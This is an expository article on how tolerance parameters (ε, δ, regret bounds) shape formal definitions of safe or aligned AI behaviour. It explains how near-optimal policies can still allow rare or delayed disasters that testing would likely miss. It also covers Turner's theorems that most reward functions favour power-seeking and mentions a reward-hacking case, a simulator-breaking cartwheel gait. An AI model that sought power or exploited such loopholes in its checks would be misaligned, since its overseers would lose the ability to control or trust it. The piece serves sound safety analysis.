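# How tolerance parameters shape formal definitions of safe or aligned behavior

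## What a tolerance parameter is

A tolerance parameter is a number in a definition or theorem that sets how far behavior may fall short of the ideal and still count as meeting it. In machining, for example, a shaft ordered at 20 millimetres, give or take 0.05, passes inspection at 20.03. A formal definition of safe or aligned AI behavior may likewise require a system to perform within a set margin of the best possible one, or to cause harm with probability below one in a thousand.

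### States, actions and rewards

Most of these definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes the basic loop. The agent observes a state, such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs, and picks an action, such as a motor command or a treatment. It then receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each state.

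The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, the reward for each move, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. If the past also matters, the modeler has to include it in the state.

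The return is the total reward that a policy collects, with later rewards usually counted for less. The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. Because chance plays a part in most environments and in many policies, researchers compare policies by their expected return:

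J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁, ... are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over the random outcomes that can occur while the agent follows π. An optimal policy, π*, has a value of J at least as high as any other policy's. Steier gives the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 roughly the next hundred steps matter. Events far beyond the horizon have little effect on J. For example, a loss of 1,000 points at step 1,000 lowers J by about 0.04.

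### Gaps, failure probabilities and accumulated losses

One kind of tolerance is an allowed gap in value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a policy ε-suboptimal if J(π) ≥ J(π*) − ε, meaning that its expected return is at most ε below the best possible. Other researchers call the same policy ε-optimal.

Suppose a delivery robot can take four routes to a customer, with returns of 100, 98, 95 and 60. The third route crosses a playground, and the fourth is merely slow. The definition permits any route whose return is at most ε below the best. At ε = 0 it permits only the first route, and at ε = 2 it also permits the second. The playground route is excluded until ε reaches 5, the difference between 100 and 95, and is permitted at every larger value. A designer who chose 5 because five points out of a hundred sounded strict would permit the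 playground route without having considered it.

Another kind of tolerance is a failure probability, written δ, which is the chance a definition allows that the required behavior does not occur. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses it for walking robots and drones. The paper defines a safe set of states and requires the robot to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying inside it at every step of an episode (one run from start to finish).

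Learning theory often combines a tolerance for the size of an error with a tolerance for the probability of failure. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if with probability at least 1 − δ it produces an ε-optimal policy after a specified number of episodes. Here ε is the amount of return by which the policy may fall short of optimal, and δ is the maximum allowed probability that misleading data lead the learner to a worse policy than that.

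The remaining kind, regret, is a running total. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines it as the gap between the best expected return and the expected return of the policy in use, summed over episodes. A robot that takes the 98-point route for 200 deliveries has a regret of 400, the same as a robot that takes the 60-point route ten times and the best route 190 times. Dann and colleagues point out that in medicine, a few severe complications and many minor side effects can likewise produce the same total.

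Researchers usually ask for sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per episode goes to zero. If the robot's regret after T deliveries is 40√T, it loses an average of 4 points per delivery over the first 100 deliveries and 0.4 over the first 10,000, though its total loss rises from 400 points to 4,000.

As Dann and colleagues state it, a PAC guarantee caps the number of episodes in which the gap exceeds ε. Smaller gaps don't count, however often they occur. With ε = 5, a robot that crosses the playground every day for years makes no errors by this count. Many algorithms built for such guarantees stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of optimal.

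### Why the tolerance is seldom zero

A definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0 would be cleaner, and almost nothing would satisfy it.

In finite time, an agent can learn the dynamics of its environment only up to some non-zero error. For this reason, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) include an ε in their bound in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they prove that their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in finitely many episodes. For a small environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Steier gives the number of episodes needed as S·A·H³/ε², up to constants and logarithmic factors. Cutting ε to a tenth of its value therefore requires a hundred times as much data, and ε = 0 would take infinitely many episodes. Reducing δ requires much less additional data because δ enters only through log(1/δ). Lowering it from one failure in a hundred to one in ten thousand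 only doubles that factor. One would therefore expect to see a very small δ alongside a generous ε, and the small δ should not impress a reader much.

Mestres and colleagues stress that the methods engineers use in practice to train robots produce biased estimates of both reward and safety. Their theorem therefore bounds a policy's violation of the safety limit by the size of the bias plus a sampling error. More data reduces the sampling error but not the bias, so an engineer who wants the original limit to hold has to aim for a stricter one.

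Optimizers also stop before they reach the best policy, often without anyone noticing. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot on which researchers had tested algorithms for years. A later search found a cartwheeling gait that beat the earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls even near-optimal agents for real-world goals extremely unlikely, though it names chess and Diplomacy as settings where near-optimality may be within reach. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but nobody can compute the best possible return for a goal like running a hospital well, so nobody could check that an agent had come within ε of it.

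Many models of behavior are deliberately random. They use a softmax rule, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that such policies give every action some probability. A parameter β sets how sharply the rule favors better actions. With β = 0.1, the delivery robot would take the playground route about 1 percent of the time and its other three routes about 41, 34 and 25 percent. A higher β makes the playground route less likely, but no finite β brings its probability to zero. No softmax policy could therefore meet a definition that required a zero chance of crossing the playground.

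### The unit

In the robot example, ε = 5 means five points of expected return, on a delivery that starts at the depot, for a robot that commits to one route. If any part of that changes, the same 5 allows different behavior. To interpret a tolerance, a reader therefore needs to know its unit, whether it bounds an average or a worst case, and which cases it covers.

How strict "ε = 5" is depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, the routes return 1,000, 980, 950 and 600. With ε still at 5, only the first route qualifies, and the playground route doesn't qualify until ε reaches 50. The task itself hasn't changed, because multiplying rewards by a positive constant preserves every preference between policies, including preferences between gambles over outcomes, as Skalse and colleagues explain in their work on reward learning. A robot that maximizes rewards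 behaves the same way on either scale.

Researchers have several ways to give the number a definite meaning, and each has a drawback. Dann and colleagues restrict every reward to the range from 0 to 1, so the gap in an episode of H steps cannot exceed H. But an ε of 5 is then half the largest possible gap in a ten-step episode and half a percent of it in a thousand-step one.

A relative tolerance avoids the problem of scale. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), which deals with language models that must serve users with different priorities, requires a return of at least (1 − ε′) times the optimum, minus δ′. The ε′ is a share of the best return, and δ′ is an amount of reward, not a probability. With ε′ = 0.05 and δ′ = 0, the robot's floor is 95 in the original units and 950 in the larger ones, so the same three routes pass both times. But suppose every route in the original units also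 earns a fixed bonus of 900 points for delivering. The returns become 1,000, 998, 995 and 960, the floor is 950, and all four routes pass. The bonus would not change which routes pass under an absolute ε.

Normalized regret divides the loss by the difference between the best and worst returns. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a normalized regret to measure how much harm an error in an inferred reward can do. For the playground route, the figure is 5/40, or 0.125, whatever the scale or bonus. But it depends on the worst option. If the robot had a fifth route that ended in a canal, with a return of −900, the playground route's figure would fall to 0.005 even though the route itself had not changed.

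### Average or worst case

Expected return is an average, and many safety limits also apply to averages. A common approach assigns a cost to each unsafe event and caps the expected total. Vignola and colleagues use a cap of this form. A policy can satisfy it even if some individual runs exceed the cap.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a very small environment to show how a limit on expected damage can be exceeded in individual episodes. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right stops both. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay at or below 5, the best policy in that paper goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its average damage is also 5, but about a third of episodes exceed that. The stricter version,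 in which total damage must stay within the limit with probability one, is one of the standard options in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

A failure probability lies between the two. It limits how often a system fails but not how badly. Mestres and colleagues' drone takes 1,000 control steps in a ten-second flight. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the drone leaves the safe set in one flight out of a hundred, but then stays outside for 500 steps. It meets the probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 5 per flight. Mestres and colleagues prove that, without discounting, capping this expected number at δ is enough to guarantee the probability limit, but the drone's expected number is 500 times that cap. In the experiments, the team trained with the expected-cost form because the probability form tended to stall learning.

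### Which cases the number covers

A robot that always starts at the depot and takes the best route has a gap of zero. But its policy also contains instructions for states that it never reaches from the depot, and those could be terrible. If someone sets the robot down at the playground gate, it may drive straight across the playground. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by calling a policy ε-value aligned only if its expected return is at most ε below the best possible in every state. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. The same ε is much stricter when it applies to every state than when it applies only to the starting point.

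The effect of ε also depends on which policies are available. The playground route became acceptable only at ε = 5 because the robot had to commit to a single route. If the robot can choose at random, a policy that crosses the playground with probability p and otherwise takes the best route loses only 5p points on average. At ε = 2, it can cross on up to 40 percent of deliveries. Any ε above zero allows some chance of crossing, so a near-optimal policy can still include rare disasters.

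What a tolerance permits also depends on the benchmark. Vignola and colleagues prove that their learner is near-optimal relative to the best policy it can reach through a chain of safe changes, with a safety margin. Better policies may exist beyond that region. If the delivery robot could never safely establish that the 100-point route was acceptable, its benchmark would be 98, and the playground route would count as near-optimal at ε = 3.

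The meaning of δ depends on which random event it refers to. In Brown and colleagues' test, one δ limits how often a misaligned robot passes and another limits how often an aligned robot fails. Vignola and colleagues guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the learning process, that every policy the algorithm runs keeps its *expected* cost under the limit. A smaller δ there gives more confidence in the average but no protection against a single run with a high cost. Mestres and colleagues need two separate numbers, one for the chance that the robot leaves the safe set during an episode and one for the chance that the estimates behind a training update were inaccurate.

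## What a near-optimal policy may do

A policy can come within ε of the best possible return and still do something disastrous if it does so rarely or late. The tolerance ε limits the shortfall in expected discounted return, which is an average over runs that begin at the agent's usual starting point.

### Rare losses

Suppose the delivery robot follows the best policy except in one situation, which it meets on a fraction p of its runs, and what it does there costs it L points. Its expected return is then pL below the best. The policy is ε-optimal as long as pL ≤ ε, or

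p ≤ ε/L

An ε-optimal policy may suffer a loss of size L with probability up to ε/L. Suppose a robot's best route returns 100 points on average, and its designer accepts any policy that averages at least 99.9. The designer could get a robot that loses 1,000 points in a state it reaches once in 10,000 runs, because that loss lowers the average by only 0.1 points.

| Size of the loss (L) | Highest probability at ε = 0.1 | Highest probability at ε = 5 |
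|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |

The robot in this example does the same terrible thing every time it reaches the state, but a tester who watches 1,000 runs has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it.

The formula also implies that, ignoring discounting, the robot has at most an ε/L probability of entering a state from which its expected return is L or more below the best policy's. This is because no policy can beat the best one from any state, so the robot can't make up for a shortfall in one state by outperforming the best policy in another. Any risk of an accident under the best policy is additional to this bound.

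Designers can use this limit by choosing L themselves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses a safety rule that steps in whenever the learner picks a flagged action and penalizes the learner each time. If the learner ends up within ε of the best policy for this training problem, switching the rule off adds at most ε divided by the penalty to the policy's expected safety cost. Making the penalty ten times as large therefore cuts this bound to a tenth for the same ε. But the performance guarantee loosens by the penalty times the chance that the comparison policy would trigger the rule, so a larger penalty also weakens that guarantee.

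All of this applies only to losses that the reward function records. The delivery robot loses five points by taking the playground route. If the reward function ignores accidents, the robot loses the same five points whether or not it hits a child, and ε/L does not limit how often it hits one.

### Late losses

Discounting makes room for much larger losses. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 points at step 1,000 counts for only about 0.043, so at ε = 0.1 the robot may suffer it on every single run. By step 2,000 the same ε has room for a certain loss of about 54 million points. With both effects together, a policy that risks a loss of L at step t with probability p remains ε-optimal as long as

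p · γᵗ · L ≤ ε

Economists encountered the same problem in game theory. In 1980 Roy Radner defined an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy at any point, with the gain discounted back to the beginning of the game. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, illustrate the problem with a one-player game. In each period the player either continues, for no reward, or ends the game and receives −1. The best plan is to continue forever. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a plan to end the game at step 459 also qualifies, because a loss of 1 at that step is less than 0.01 when discounted to the start. Even if ε is reduced to a millionth, a plan to end the game at step 1,375 qualifies.

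Mailath and his coauthors propose measuring the gain at the moment of the decision instead. By that standard, the player may never end the game if ε is below 1. They also prove that the two standards agree on deterministic strategies if the game has a fixed last period and finitely many actions, and ε is small enough. Longer games require a smaller ε, because the loss from a late mistake must still exceed ε after discounting.

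A loose tolerance can also allow good behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate. When they play a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players betray each other from the first round. Suppose they play 500 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99, and each cooperates until the other betrays. A player can gain only by betraying in the last round, and that gain of one point equals about 0.007 when discounted to the start. At ε = 0.01, this cooperation satisfies Radner's definition. If the gain is instead measured at the moment of decision, only constant betrayal qualifies for any ε below 1.

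### Near-optimal from the start, or from every state

Researchers use the name "ε-optimal" both for near-optimality on average over the usual starting points and for the stronger, every-state requirement in Brown and colleagues' definition of value alignment. Write V^π(s) for the expected return of policy π on a run that begins in state s, and V\*(s) for the best possible. The stronger requirement is then

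V^π(s) ≥ V\*(s) − ε for every state s

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls the weaker property ε-optimal and the stronger one, which must hold from every state, uniformly ε-optimal. But Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says that "ε-optimal" traditionally means the stronger property. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) notes another usage, in which "stationary ε-optimal" means near-optimal from every state and "semi-stationary" means near-optimal from one. When a paper says only "ε-optimal", the words "for every s" in its definition indicate the stronger property.

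The every-state version closes the loophole for rare states. A state that the robot reaches once in 10,000 runs now counts as much as the depot, so a policy that loses 1,000 points there fails for any ε below 1,000. This version also closes the loophole for late mistakes, as long as the harm follows promptly, because discounting starts over at each state. The player who ends the game at step 459 loses a full point when the loss is measured from that step.

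A near-optimal policy may still risk a rare bad outcome in every state, as long as the expected loss stays within ε. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, for example, the robot may run a one-in-a-million risk of losing 1,000 points at each step, for as long as it operates.

A near-optimal policy may also cause delayed harm. Suppose a decision today causes a loss of 1,000 points 1,000 steps later, and nothing done in between can prevent it. When the robot makes the decision, it falls only 0.043 points short of the best policy. Afterwards it doesn't fall short at all, because by then even the best policy would suffer the loss. If the decision also saves the robot 0.05 points today, the best policy makes the same choice, so even ε = 0 doesn't exclude it. In that case the problem comes from the discount factor, and changing the tolerance can't fix it.

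A policy that is exactly optimal on average over starting states is often optimal from each of them too. Grand-Clément notes that this is true if a run has some chance of starting in every state. With a positive ε, a policy can be near-optimal on average but far from optimal from some states. For example, the average gap can be 0.1 even if the gap is 1,000 from a state where one run in 10,000 begins.

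Near-optimality from every state is a reasonable requirement when the environment is finite and fully known. As Grand-Clément points out, most standard algorithms already return policies that are optimal from every state. In infinite environments, there may be no optimal policy. In *Transience in Countable MDPs*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a fair coin moves the agent up or down an endless ladder. At rung i the agent may step off, which carries a 2⁻ⁱ probability of falling into a trap, and staying on the ladder forever counts as failure. Waiting for a higher rung always lowers the risk, but no rung brings it to zero. For every ε above zero, some policy therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, but no policy does so for ε = 0. Kiefer and colleagues prove that for objectives of this kind, a single policy that uses no memory or randomness can come within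 ε of the best from every state.

### Probably approximately aligned policies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, based their definition of alignment on the every-state requirement. They imagine an AI agent that sets tax rates and public spending. Each citizen has a bounded utility for every possible state of society. A social welfare function combines these utilities into one number, which may be the plain average or a mean that gives more weight to people who are badly off. The agent's reward at each step is the expected welfare of the state that follows. The agent is aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximize expected discounted welfare.

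A policy is "δ-ε probably approximately aligned" if, from any given state, it comes within ε of the best possible discounted social welfare with probability at least 1 − δ. Before each decision, the paper's planner simulates possible futures at random and polls a random sample of citizens about them. δ is the allowed chance that misleading samples produce a plan that falls short by more than ε.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists if the agent has an accurate enough world model, meaning a model that predicts how likely each next state is after each action. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, which is zero for a perfect model. For every state and action, the error d must satisfy

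d < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

where ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals of discounted welfare. With γ = 0.99 and ε at 1 percent of ΔW, the right-hand side is about 10⁻¹³. To predict the toss of a fair coin that accurately, a model would have to put the probability of heads within 0.00000025 of one half. The government's model would need the same accuracy about every available policy measure in every possible state of society. If it gave zero probability to anything that can actually happen, its error would be infinite and it would fail for every ε.

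The condition contains ε but not δ. The planner can reduce δ by drawing more samples, but reducing ε requires better knowledge of how society works. Berdoz and Wattenhofer also show that the same accuracy suffices for δ = 0. Even then, a sample can be misleading, but it can reduce welfare by at most its full range, so if it is unlikely enough, the expected loss stays within ε.

Even a perfect world model wouldn't make the planner practical. With γ = 0.9, two possible actions and an ε of one tenth of ΔW, the theorem's settings require the planner to look 64 steps ahead and simulate more than 10⁶⁰⁰ branches. Berdoz and Wattenhofer count this as computable because the number of branches doesn't depend on how many states society can be in, and they leave efficiency to later work. They also exclude the rule that judges a society by its worst-off member, since a poll of 1,000 people in a population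 of a million would miss that person 99.9 percent of the time.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could serve as a primary tool for social decisions. The best available knowledge limits how accurate a world model can be, and therefore how small ε can be. Measuring that accuracy exactly would require knowing the true dynamics.

They therefore use a weaker property, which they call safety. A safe policy avoids destructive decisions, after which even the best possible policy could not achieve welfare of at least ω. More exactly, for every action the policy might take, the best achievable welfare afterwards must average at least ω, with probability at least 1 − δ. A safe policy can be built by adding a filter to any existing policy, including one built on a language model. The filter estimates the best achievable result of each action and blocks the action unless that estimate exceeds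 ω by a margin for error.

The filter works with a world model of any quality, but a worse model requires a wider margin, and a wide enough margin blocks everything. Even so, an alignment guarantee requires a much more accurate model. At γ = 0.99, a model error of 5 × 10⁻⁷ adds a tenth of the welfare range to the filter's margin. For an alignment guarantee with ε equal to a tenth of the welfare range, the error would have to be 40,000 times smaller.

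The weaker property drops any requirement to do well. A government could keep its citizens miserable for decades and still count as safe, as long as a better policy could have rescued them at any time. Because ω applies to an average over outcomes, the property can also allow gambles. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100 and ω is 60. An action with a one-in-four chance of ruin, worth 0, and a three-in-four chance of a future worth 80 averages exactly 60, so the definition allows it.

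### Power-seeking without optimality

In 2021 Alexander Turner and several coauthors proved that in many environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the agent alive and its options open. They call this seeking power. Real agents are not optimal, so one might hope the tendency disappears when policies need only be within some tolerance of optimal.

Turner's thesis tests this hope. If optimal agents gain more power from one action than from another, then so do ε-optimal agents, for some ε above zero. His ε bounds the average loss per step from every state. When ε is as large as the range of rewards, every policy is ε-optimal. Turner doesn't find his results for ε-optimal agents very interesting in practice, because they may hold only for extremely small ε.

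*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality altogether. Its opening example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible utility functions. The table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives when he picks the best outcome, when he picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 (satisficing), and when he ignores utility and picks at random.

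| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Satisficing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

A maximizer survives under four of the six utility functions. If a utility function makes death the best outcome, swapping the ghost's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best instead. Each utility function that favors death therefore has two counterparts that favor survival.

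Turner and Tadepalli generalize this with a property they call retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and chooses between a set of outcomes A (death) and a set B (the fruits). The rule is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every choice that favors A into one that favors B. A rule that runs into the ghost whatever its parameter isn't retargetable. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same result twice, then among all the rearrangements of any parameter, at least n times as many make the rule favor B as make it favor A.

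The proofs cover many relaxed decision rules, including satisficing, softmax choice, taking the best of k random options, and even deliberately picking the worst outcome. They also cover quantilizing, or choosing at random from the top fraction of some base distribution of options, but only when the base is uniform. The result therefore doesn't cover a base drawn from ordinary human behavior, which would give little weight to extreme options. It holds trivially for random choice, since two of the three outcomes involve staying alive.

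The satisficer in the table is a weak case, favoring survival under two utility functions and indifferent under the other four. It still meets Turner and Tadepalli's definition of "most", which ignores ties. Averaged over the six rows, all three rules lead to survival two-thirds of the time, which is the share of outcomes that involve survival. The tendency in this example therefore depends on the number of options and not on how hard the agent optimizes, so loosening a tolerance wouldn't remove it. Because the dice-roller shows it too, the tendency alone is no evidence that an agent wants power.

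An agent's skill matters when it has to find its options first. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the agent explores a temple full of traps. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a planner that maximizes the value of the final screen leaves the room under most reward functions. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the room, and no change of reward could make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably could be redirected by changing the reward. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable in general, since people value methods they can direct at many different tasks.

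"Most parameter settings" here means most rearrangements of a utility function's values, with each rearrangement counted equally. But designers choose rewards deliberately, and Turner acknowledges in his thesis that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others. The count therefore doesn't give the probability that a particular system will seek power. Power-seeking also isn't always harmful, since it includes behavior like staying alive in Pac-Man, which is good play.

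The theorems describe how a decision rule responds to its parameter, which for a trained system is the reward function used in training. But Turner and Tadepalli stress that a trained agent may not pursue that reward at all. They speculate that different rewards would instill different internal goals, most of which would favor gaining power. In 2022 they wrote that there was no immediate danger, because the agents of the time couldn't learn such complex plans. Agents have since become far more capable, so this is much less reassuring now, but the link from rewards to internal goals remains a conjecture.

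## Results that hold for every tolerance, below a threshold, or only at zero

Turner's theorem about ε-optimal agents holds for some ε above zero, which may be extremely small. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem about an AI government holds for every ε above zero, as long as the world model is accurate enough for that ε. Logicians call "for every" and "there is" quantifiers, and changing their order can change what a guarantee means.

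### The order of the quantifiers

Suppose that a delivery robot measures distances with an error of δ metres and, in a city with k junctions, loses kδ points a day as a result. (Here δ is not a failure probability.) The daily loss is at most ε whenever δ is at most ε/k, so a small enough δ exists for every city and every ε. At ε = 1, the error can be at most a centimetre in a city with 100 junctions and a tenth of a millimetre in a city with 10,000.

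A manufacturer who wants to sell the same sensor everywhere needs a stronger guarantee, that one δ works for every city. Mathematicians call this a uniform result. A δ of a tenth of a millimetre works for every city if none has more than 10,000 junctions. But if cities can be any size, no single δ above zero works for all of them, even though each city has one that works for it.

Suppose the robot learns from experience and, in a city with k junctions, loses k/n points on day n. Its daily loss goes to zero in every city, but this guarantee doesn't specify when the loss will be small. On day 1,000, the robot loses a tenth of a point in the city with 100 junctions and 1,000 points in a city with a million. Some shutdown guarantees have margins that depend on the environment, like the sensor made for one city, and many regret bounds apply only in the limit.

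Some guarantees can be achieved for every tolerance ε above zero, though what they require depends on ε. Others hold on one side of a threshold and fail on the other, and a few hold only when ε is zero.

### Agreement at any tolerance, for a price

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective f gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages, update their beliefs and compare the scores they expect. They have reached agreement if, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

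Pr( |Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between two agents' expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ limits the chance of a larger gap. If a person expects a plan to score 0.8 for safety and ε = 0.1, the AI's expectation must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Both expectations can be wrong, because the definition compares the agents only with each other. The agents also share the scoring functions from the start, so the model can represent a disagreement about values only as a disagreement about states.

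Nayebi proves that agreement is possible for every ε and δ above zero. His agents are ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, and they need at most about

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of states in the largest task. He also proves a minimum. For some objectives and starting beliefs, no method of communication can succeed with fewer than about MN² log(1/ε) bits, however clever the agents are.

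The table applies these formulas to five objectives and three agents, with δ = 0.1. Both formulas omit constant factors, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful.

| ε | Minimum (bits) | Second term of the maximum (messages) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 2.7 billion |
| 0.01 | 300 | 270 billion |
| 0.001 | 450 | 27 trillion |

Each additional decimal place of agreement adds 150 bits to the minimum and multiplies the second term of the maximum by 100. Each ε therefore has a finite budget, but no single budget is enough for every ε.

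The large exponents come from dividing δ among pairs of agents and objectives. Once the agents have a common starting belief, a given pair can agree on one objective after about N³/(εδ)² messages. For all pairs to agree at once, Nayebi divides δ by N², which multiplies the number of messages by N⁴. Dividing δ again among the M objectives multiplies it by M², and running the procedure once per objective multiplies it by M again. In ordinary learning problems, reducing δ requires little extra data, but in this upper bound, cutting δ to a tenth increases the number of messages as much as cutting ε to a tenth.

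For large tasks, the tolerance ε may hardly affect how many bits agents must exchange. Nayebi considers a class of protocols in which each bit can shift the odds by only a limited factor and the agents first work out a common starting belief. He proves that they need at least about MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case, where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. With a million states and ν = 0.5, Dν is 500,000, while log(1/ε) is about 10 at ε = 0.001. Relaxing ε to 0.5 would lower the sum in parentheses only from about 500,010 to 500,001. Because the bound also grows with D, a number of bits that suffices for a small task may be far too few for a larger one.

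Agents with limited computing power have to estimate each other's expectations by sampling, and Nayebi derives a running time for them that is exponential in 1/(εδ)². In his example, two agents have one objective, a common starting belief and ε = δ = 1/2, so they may disagree by half the scale and may miss even that target half the time. Their messages must also pass, loosely, for those of ideal reasoners. The number of steps is about 1 followed by 19 trillion zeros. That figure is for one particular algorithm, and a better one might need far fewer steps. But Nayebi also proves that any sampling protocol of this type can need a number of samples exponential in D, because the agents may disagree about a state so rare that they would almost never draw it.

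He concludes that designers should use few objectives. He also suggests setting separate ε and δ budgets for the parts of a task where safety matters most, since under a single requirement for the whole state space, most of the effort would go to states where little is at stake.

### Cooperation above a threshold

The prisoner's dilemma has a sharp threshold that is easy to calculate. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player receives.

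| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Two players play T rounds, both know T, and each cares about the average payoff per round. In Radner's approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, ε limits how much either player can raise that average by switching strategy.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game. If both do this, they cooperate in every round and average 3 points. A player who instead defects first in round t gains 2 points in that round. In each of the T − t rounds that remain, the other player defects, so the deserter gets at most 1 point instead of 3. The total change is at most

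2 − 2(T − t)

which is largest in the last round, when no time remains for punishment. The best deviation therefore gains 2 points in total, or 2/T per round. Cooperation in every round is an ε-equilibrium exactly when ε ≥ 2/T. Cleverer strategies can't lower this threshold, since a player who expects cooperation in the last round can always gain 2 points by defecting there.

With 100 rounds the threshold is 0.02, and with 1,000 rounds it is 0.002. For every ε above zero, there is a game long enough to allow full cooperation. Radner made this point in 1980 about firms that hold back production to keep prices high. The length needed grows as ε shrinks, so no single length works for every ε.

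At ε = 0, the players defect in every round. Suppose there were a last round in which either player might cooperate. That player would earn more by defecting, and the other couldn't punish this, because both defect in all later rounds anyway. So no such round exists, and each player earns 1 point per round. Any positive ε allows some cooperation. With 100 rounds and ε = 0.001, a player may cooperate in the last round with probability 0.1, which lowers that player's average score by 0.001 points. Full cooperation has a threshold at ε = 2/T, while constant defection is guaranteed only at ε = 0.

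The stricter tolerance makes both players worse off. Two countries trying to keep a truce therefore have reason to want some slack in how they pursue their interests, but the customers of Radner's firms would want none. A smaller ε brings the players closer to an exact equilibrium, and whether that is good depends on the equilibrium.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey work that uses approximate equilibria as certificates of alignment. In the basic version, two language-model policies answer the same prompts and a model of human preferences picks the better answer. An aligned policy is one that no rival beats more than half the time. To measure how far a policy π is from this ideal, researchers use the duality gap:

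max J(π₁, π) − min J(π, π₂)

J is the first policy's win rate against the second, the maximum is over rivals π₁, and the minimum is over rivals π₂. This definition omits the penalty that many methods add to keep the policies close to a starting model. If the gap is at most ε, the policy is an ε-approximate Nash policy. Cai and colleagues call a small gap a formal certificate of approximate alignment.

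At ε = 0.1, the certificate means that no rival wins more than 55 percent of comparisons. A policy can meet this limit while losing every comparison on 10 percent of prompts, if it does as well as any rival on the other 90 percent. The best rival then wins all of the comparisons in the first group and half of those in the second, which comes to 55 percent. A comparison also records only which answer people prefer, so a loss counts the same whether the answer was dull or got somebody killed.

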